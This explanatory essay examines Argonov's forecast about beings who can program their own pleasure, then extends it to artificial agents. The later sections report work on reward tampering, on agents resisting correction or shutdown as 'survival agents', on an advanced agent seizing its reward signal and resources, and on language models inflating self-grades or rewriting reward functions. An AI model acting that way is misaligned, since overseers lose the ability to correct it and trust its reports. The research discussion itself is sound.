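The issue affects Argonov's forecast because his two scenarios assume that comfort is either a total amount, or a concentration or rate. If comfort is instead a pattern of organisation, it may be neither. Researchers could discover that pattern and still not know whether pleasure has a maximum.

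### The search for a physical measure of pleasure

Argonov discussed several candidates for the physical basis of pleasure and favoured the general idea that pleasure indicates the "vitality" of a neural system. One candidate was the activity of opioid receptors in "hedonic hotspots", tiny areas where certain drugs make rats like sweet tastes more. In 2014 he mentioned two hotspots, in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum. Researchers have found others in the cortex and the brainstem.

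Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, reported another hotspot in a region that receives signals about smell. On different days, they injected the region with an opioid drug, the brain chemical orexin, and muscimol, which acts on receptors for the neurotransmitter GABA. Each made rats show more liking for sugar. In a neighbouring area, the opioid drug slightly reduced liking. None produced signs of liking before the sugar arrived.

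Pleasure is unlikely to be simply an amount or concentration of opioids, because three different chemicals increased liking in one place and the same opioid drug had opposite effects in two places. A hotspot seems to amplify pleasure as part of a larger circuit, which fits the idea that organisation matters more than any particular substance. The drugs could still act through some common physical quantity further along the circuit, but nobody has identified one.

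Another candidate comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that the brain acts to minimise "free energy", roughly a measure of how badly it predicts what its senses detect. One objection to using this as a theory of pleasure is that a dark, silent room is very predictable, but few people enjoy staying in one. A defender could answer that human brains predict food and company, so the room would soon violate their predictions. Argonov points out that Friston's free energy is a quantity of information, not the physical energy a cell uses. If it turned out to measure pleasure, brains made of different materials could share it, and Argonov's argument for a common physical quantity would be unnecessary.

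Sergey Murik's proposal is the most concrete. The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside, and Murik links pleasant emotions to an increase in this difference and unpleasant ones to a decrease. Argonov cites evidence that opiates increase it in some neurons and that phantom-limb pain accompanies a decrease. These are only correlations, and neurons also reduce the difference whenever they fire, including during pleasant experiences. Murata and Berridge's results are also hard to square with the proposal, because muscimol normally quietens neurons and orexin normally excites them, yet both increased liking in the same spot. Murik could still be right about neurons elsewhere in the brain, but he would have to specify which ones.

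In *Principia Qualia* (2016), Michael Johnson looks for a more abstract universal measure of pleasure. He assumes that a mathematical object could represent everything about a conscious experience, and proposes that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience. Brains made of different materials could have experiences with the same symmetry, so his theory doesn't require Argonov's common substance or force.

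Johnson acknowledged that researchers lacked the theory and data to test this directly, so he suggested indirect tests. If he is right, pleasant brain states should be easier to compress, just as a repetitive picture makes a smaller computer file. Weak magnetic pulses to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, should also feel better at harmonious frequencies, such as 1, 2 and 4 hertz, than at slightly mismatched ones, such as 1.01, 2.01 and 3.98. But a positive result might show only that harmony causes pleasure, as it often does in music, and not that pleasure is symmetry.

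### What would confirm or refute the postulates?

No experiment could prove a claim about all possible conscious creatures, but some results would strongly support or undermine each postulate.

| Postulate | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One quantity controls deliberate action | Researchers find a brain quantity that predicts people's deliberate choices, and changing it changes the choices | Two quantities influence deliberate choices independently, or people repeatedly choose against the proposed one |
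| 2. That quantity corresponds to pleasure | It rises and falls with reported pleasure, even when researchers alter wanting and liking separately | It makes people pursue something while their pleasure, felt and expected, stays the same or falls |
| 3. It is physically similar in all conscious creatures | The same quantity tracks pleasure in animals with very different brains | Two kinds of creature clearly feel pleasure but have no such quantity in common |
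| 4. Intellect aims at the greatest utility | People who understand their options choose the greater lifetime total, even when it conflicts with other things they care about | People knowingly give up utility for something else, as the parent does by saving the child |

Postulate 3 would be the hardest to test. An octopus cannot report what it feels as humans can, so researchers would need another way to recognise its pleasure. If they looked for the quantity they had found in humans, they would be assuming the postulate they wanted to test. They could instead replace part of a volunteer's brain with different materials and ask whether pleasure still felt the same. But if the new parts did exactly the same job as the old ones, the volunteer would say yes even if the feeling had gone.

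## How have transhumanist writers responded, and does the argument extend to artificial agents?

Other transhumanist writers have responded little to Argonov's work on motivation, and mostly to his 2008 article or his fiction. Klymenko (2017), of Kharkiv National University, surveyed the hedonist branch of transhumanism in a Russian-language article, *Hedonism and Transhumanism*, and cited the 2008 article once, on artificial programming of motivations. Like Argonov, Klymenko worries that a state could program people to serve a nation or a "great idea" at the expense of their own happiness. But Klymenko also easily imagines hedonists shortening their lives by programming themselves for the greatest possible pleasure, and therefore wants the technology itself to be safe. Argonov relies more on people noticing that a short life usually contains less pleasure in total.

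Klymenko also cites the ethologist John Calhoun's "Universe 25" experiment as a warning. Calhoun gave mice plenty of food, water and nesting space in a metal tank. They bred quickly at first, but births later fell to zero even as the mice lived longer, and the colony died out. Critics suspect that inbreeding and poor hygiene contributed to the collapse, so the experiment is weak evidence that comfort ruins a society. But it illustrates how individuals can live longer while their population disappears. Argonov noted in 2008 that individual survival helps the species only indirectly.

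An English translation of Argonov's 2008 article is on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The moderators attached a notice that it "doesn't quite meet the bar" for contributions from new users. In an introduction, the translator links the article to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The translator suggests that people who can edit themselves will have to align their own drives too.

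### Pearce's moral case

The philosopher David Pearce, whom Argonov cites in both articles, wants some of the changes that Argonov predicts. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce makes a utilitarian case for using biology to abolish suffering. He holds that value is a kind of experience, and that people could maximise the positive kind and eventually eliminate the negative. Argonov wrote in 2008 that other authors emphasise what humanity should strive for, whereas he would try to assess what might happen. But Pearce also makes a forecast when he calls his programme "our natural destiny".

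The futures they describe could be very different, because a utilitarian counts everyone's pleasure while each of Argonov's beings maximises its own. If sympathy for suffering strangers makes such a being uncomfortable, it can either help them or delete the sympathy, and deleting it may well be easier. Klymenko raises the related problem that people without empathy would not share pleasure with others, so what a future society is like depends on how much empathy its members decide to keep.

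### Would natural selection undo the forecast?

*Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) quotes one of Argonov's techno-operas but cites neither of his articles. It describes the opera's plot, in which crystals of artificial love could tempt humanity to give up exploring space for endless pleasure. This plot is closer to the fear Argonov argued against than to his own forecast.

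Turchin and Denkenberger take that fear seriously, though they think wireheading alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction. They think it could contribute to a collapse by lowering birth rates and leading people to overdose or neglect themselves. They also point out that researchers killed the rats in the original 1954 experiments to examine their brains, contrary to the familiar story that those rats starved to death. Rats in a later experiment did starve themselves.

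Their most striking human case is a woman who had electrodes implanted in her brain to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations, and she came to use it throughout the day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to adjust the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. Argonov's reply to wireheading requires that people stop when they see that the stimulation is ruining their lives. She evidently saw this but did not stop. Her case may be another example of wanting without much liking, since the compulsive use came with attacks of anxiety.

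Even so, Turchin and Denkenberger expect natural selection to counteract widespread wireheading. Some people would resist, and in the long run minds that follow rules more than rewards might replace those that succumb. They are less sure that humanity would have enough time to adapt.

Their objection also applies to Argonov's more careful pleasure-seekers. Suppose 1,000 people program themselves for long, blissful, childless lives, while another 1,000 enjoy life less but double their numbers every century. After ten centuries the second group has 1,024,000 members, and the first still has at most 1,000. Argonov thinks natural selection stops determining what creatures enjoy once they can program themselves. But selection would still determine which programs become common, as long as parents pass them on. Argonov reasons this way about competing states but not about individuals.

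Selection supports part of his forecast, since beings who protect their lives will tend to outlast those who don't. It doesn't similarly support his prediction of high average comfort. A society could suspend selection by strictly limiting births, but someone would have to enforce the limit for the entire period the forecast covers.

### Does the argument cover machines?

Argonov's 2014 paper makes no forecast about artificial intelligence, so applying its argument to artificial agents is an extension. His postulates concern conscious creatures, and an artificial agent may feel nothing. He came closest to the subject in 2008, when he discussed cyborgs. He thought merging brains with machines would make programming motivations a problem for computer science and control theory, and allow a stricter definition of "pleasant" and "unpleasant". But he added that a cyborg, like an ordinary person,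 must have subjective sensations, will and emotions.

In a separate paper on the mind-body problem, also from 2014, Argonov proposed a test for machine consciousness. A machine would pass if it produced philosophical judgements about conscious experience without having learned them from people, which rules out language models trained on human writing.

Even an agent without feelings may be able to rewrite its goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that such an agent would normally choose not to, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued similarly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They reasoned that an agent judges a change of goals by its current goals. An agent that wants to win chess games can foresee that it will win fewer if it stops caring about chess, so it keeps that goal even though nothing prevents it from changing. This tendency is called goal stability.

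Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that goal stability depends on how the agent scores the future. They give the agent a utility function, a rule that assigns a score between 0 and 1 to whatever has happened so far. (This is not utility in Argonov's sense, the lifetime total of comfort.) The agent can replace the function at any time. It might then calculate the value of a plan in either of two ways:

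$$V_{\text{future}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k u_{k+1}(h_k)\right] \qquad V_{\text{present}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k u_0(h_k)\right]$$

Here h_k is everything that has happened up to step k, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less, and 𝔼 is the expected value. The formulas differ only in the scoring function. The left one uses whatever function the agent will have at each step, and the right one uses its present function, u₀, throughout.

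Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1 by typing a certain command. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that the agent has ten games to play and expects to win six with its current function, but would win only one with the replacement.

| How the agent scores the future | Keep the old function | Type the command | Choice |
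|---|---|---|---|
| By its future function | 6 | 10 | Type the command |
| By its present function | 6 | 1 | Keep the old function |

Everitt and colleagues call the agent in the top row "hedonistic" and the one in the bottom row "realistic". They also describe an "ignorant" agent, which uses its present function but overlooks how the command would affect its later play. It expects six wins either way, so it might type the command by accident.

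In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard (2011) had already proved that an agent that judges changes by its current utility function will not alter that function, assuming it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption and proved that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes even when it breaks ties at random. This stability is a drawback if designers give the agent the wrong goal, because the agent will resist correction.

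### Where Argonov's beings fit

Argonov's beings are realistic agents, though they look hedonistic in this sense because they willingly replace their tastes with new ones that will give them more pleasure. Under Postulate 1, their permanent final goal is comfort, and a taste is just a connection between some activity and comfort. When they change a taste, they still judge the future by the goal they have now.

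A nurse with 40 years left, for example, might have an average comfort of 7 as she is, or 9 if she reprograms herself to enjoy gardening. If her final goal is comfort, she becomes a gardener, because her total comfort rises from 280 to 360. If her final goal is her patients' recovery, she refuses, because as a gardener she would no longer help them recover. Argonov predicts that people will use the technology freely because he assumes that everyone's final goal is comfort. Someone whose final goal is her patients' recovery would use it too, but to make herself enjoy nursing more or tire of it less.

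Argonov observes that humans, unlike other animals, think about whether their motivations are good, and criticise some as dangerous or selfish. Both accounts can explain this, since people may criticise a motivation because it threatens their total comfort or because it conflicts with other things they want for their own sake. The accounts also differ on why final goals are permanent. Argonov holds that no modification of the brain could remove the drive for comfort, while Omohundro and Bostrom hold that an agent could change its final goals but would have no reason to.

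An artificial agent whose goal is to receive reward would be the closest machine equivalent to Argonov's beings. Goal stability would not stop it from wireheading. Everitt and colleagues point out that their proof covers only changes to the utility function, and that a realistic agent might still, for example, alter a chess program so that it sends high rewards for lost games. The agent would keep its goal but change what satisfies it, much as Argonov expects people to do.

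### When only survival is left

Argonov predicts that beings who have reached maximum comfort will devote themselves to staying alive, and theorists of artificial agents have independently reached a similar conclusion. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined agents that can give themselves any inputs they like. They concluded that, under reasonable conditions, an agent built to maximise reward would behave exactly like one whose only task is to survive, because once it can give itself the maximum reward at every step, it can lose reward only by ceasing to exist.

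Everitt and colleagues likewise warn that their hedonistic agent may become a "survival agent" that is hard to stop, but they add that it might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down. This probably depends on how the agent scores being switched off. It has a strong reason to resist shutdown if it counts that as zero, but no such reason if its new function returns 1 whatever happens, including after a shutdown.

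Discounting also affects how far ahead an agent plans. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the first ten steps contain about 65 per cent of the greatest possible total, and everything after the hundredth contains less than 0.003 per cent. Such an agent would care about surviving the next few steps but would hardly prepare for the death of the Sun. Argonov's formula has no discount, so his beings would prepare for it.

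Argonov's argument about survival applies better, in one respect, to machines than to the conscious beings he had in mind. A person under constant artificial stimulation would feel just as comfortable in the path of a lorry as out of it, so present comfort would give them no motive to move. A planning program doesn't need such a feeling, because it can act directly on the total reward it calculates.

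The prospect for machines is less peaceful than the one Argonov describes. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of the process that provides its reward. They reasoned that an agent cannot tell at first whether its reward depends on doing the task or only on the signal it receives, but can find out by interfering with the signal. Once it learns that the signal is enough, it has a reason to guard the signal against anyone who might switch it off, and to keep acquiring energy and resources because some small risk will always remain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this as a limiting-case analysis, so it doesn't directly predict what today's systems will do.

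Like competition for energy, this reasoning casts doubt on the peace that Argonov expects in his intensive scenario. He assumes that the danger of fighting would restrain the beings in it, but that danger would not restrain an agent much stronger than its rivals.

### Do trained systems pursue reward?

All these arguments assume an agent that wants reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that training with reward need not produce such an agent. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever processes led to the rewarded behaviour. A robot rewarded for collecting rubbish might come to pursue clean floors, or full bins, without wanting the reward itself. If it then learned how to trigger its own reward, it would have a reason not to, because doing so could change its current goals, just as someone who loves their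 family has a reason not to try heroin.

Turner's point resembles Russell's objection to psychological hedonism. Pleasure may have shaped what people want without being the thing they want. If so, people who gain control over their pleasure will not necessarily maximise it.

Experiments on language models show that rewards can produce cheating, but they don't settle what the models pursue. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do simple arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news articles. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In one condition, the reward was an external score. In another, the model also graded its own work, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

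When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its rewards rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy, measured by overlap in wording with a reference summary, stayed at about 0.05. With external scoring, accuracy was about 0.20. The models were overconfident about their summaries even when their self-grades did not affect the reward, with grades exceeding accuracy by about 0.55. Letting the grades determine the reward raised this gap to about 0.92. The inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75 per cent of the answers right.

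Africa and Ting interpret the results as wireheading. They had already proved that a reward-maximising agent would always choose to inflate its grade if this guaranteed the maximum reward and honest work did not. But Turner's account predicts the same results. Training made high grades more common because they brought high rewards, whether or not the model represented reward as a goal.

An earlier experiment came closer to testing what models do when they have access to the reward itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes how Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions, although the researchers had never trained them to do so. This happened in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, but further training against cheating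 did not eliminate it. An agent that consistently maximised reward, as Argonov's beings maximise comfort, should have rewritten its reward function almost every time it noticed the opportunity. According to the review, the training was artificial, and models might not learn such behaviour under ordinary conditions.

### Could a language model have comfort without pleasure?

The behaviour of these models is not evidence that they feel pleasure. Philosophers disagree about what pleasure is, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains how this affects whether machines could feel it. If sensory pleasure requires a distinctive felt quality, language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) probably don't have it. A machine may qualify more easily under theories that define pleasure by an attitude towards a sensation. Argonov defines pleasure as satisfaction with one's present state of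 consciousness, which excludes any machine that isn't conscious.

Some researchers therefore set consciousness aside and look for states that affect behaviour as pleasure and pain do. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) examines a study in which Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 42 models to rate conversations they had just had and to say which of two they preferred. The ratings and preferences had an average correlation of 0.47 and agreed more closely in larger, more capable models. On average, then, one measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other, which is weak support for a single underlying quantity like comfort, although the trend in larger models makes the idea worth testing further.

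*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes stricter checks, including whether several measures agree and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the situation that produced it. A model that passed them would have a state that works like comfort but might involve no feeling. Argonov allowed for such a case when he stated Postulate 2 separately from Postulate 1.
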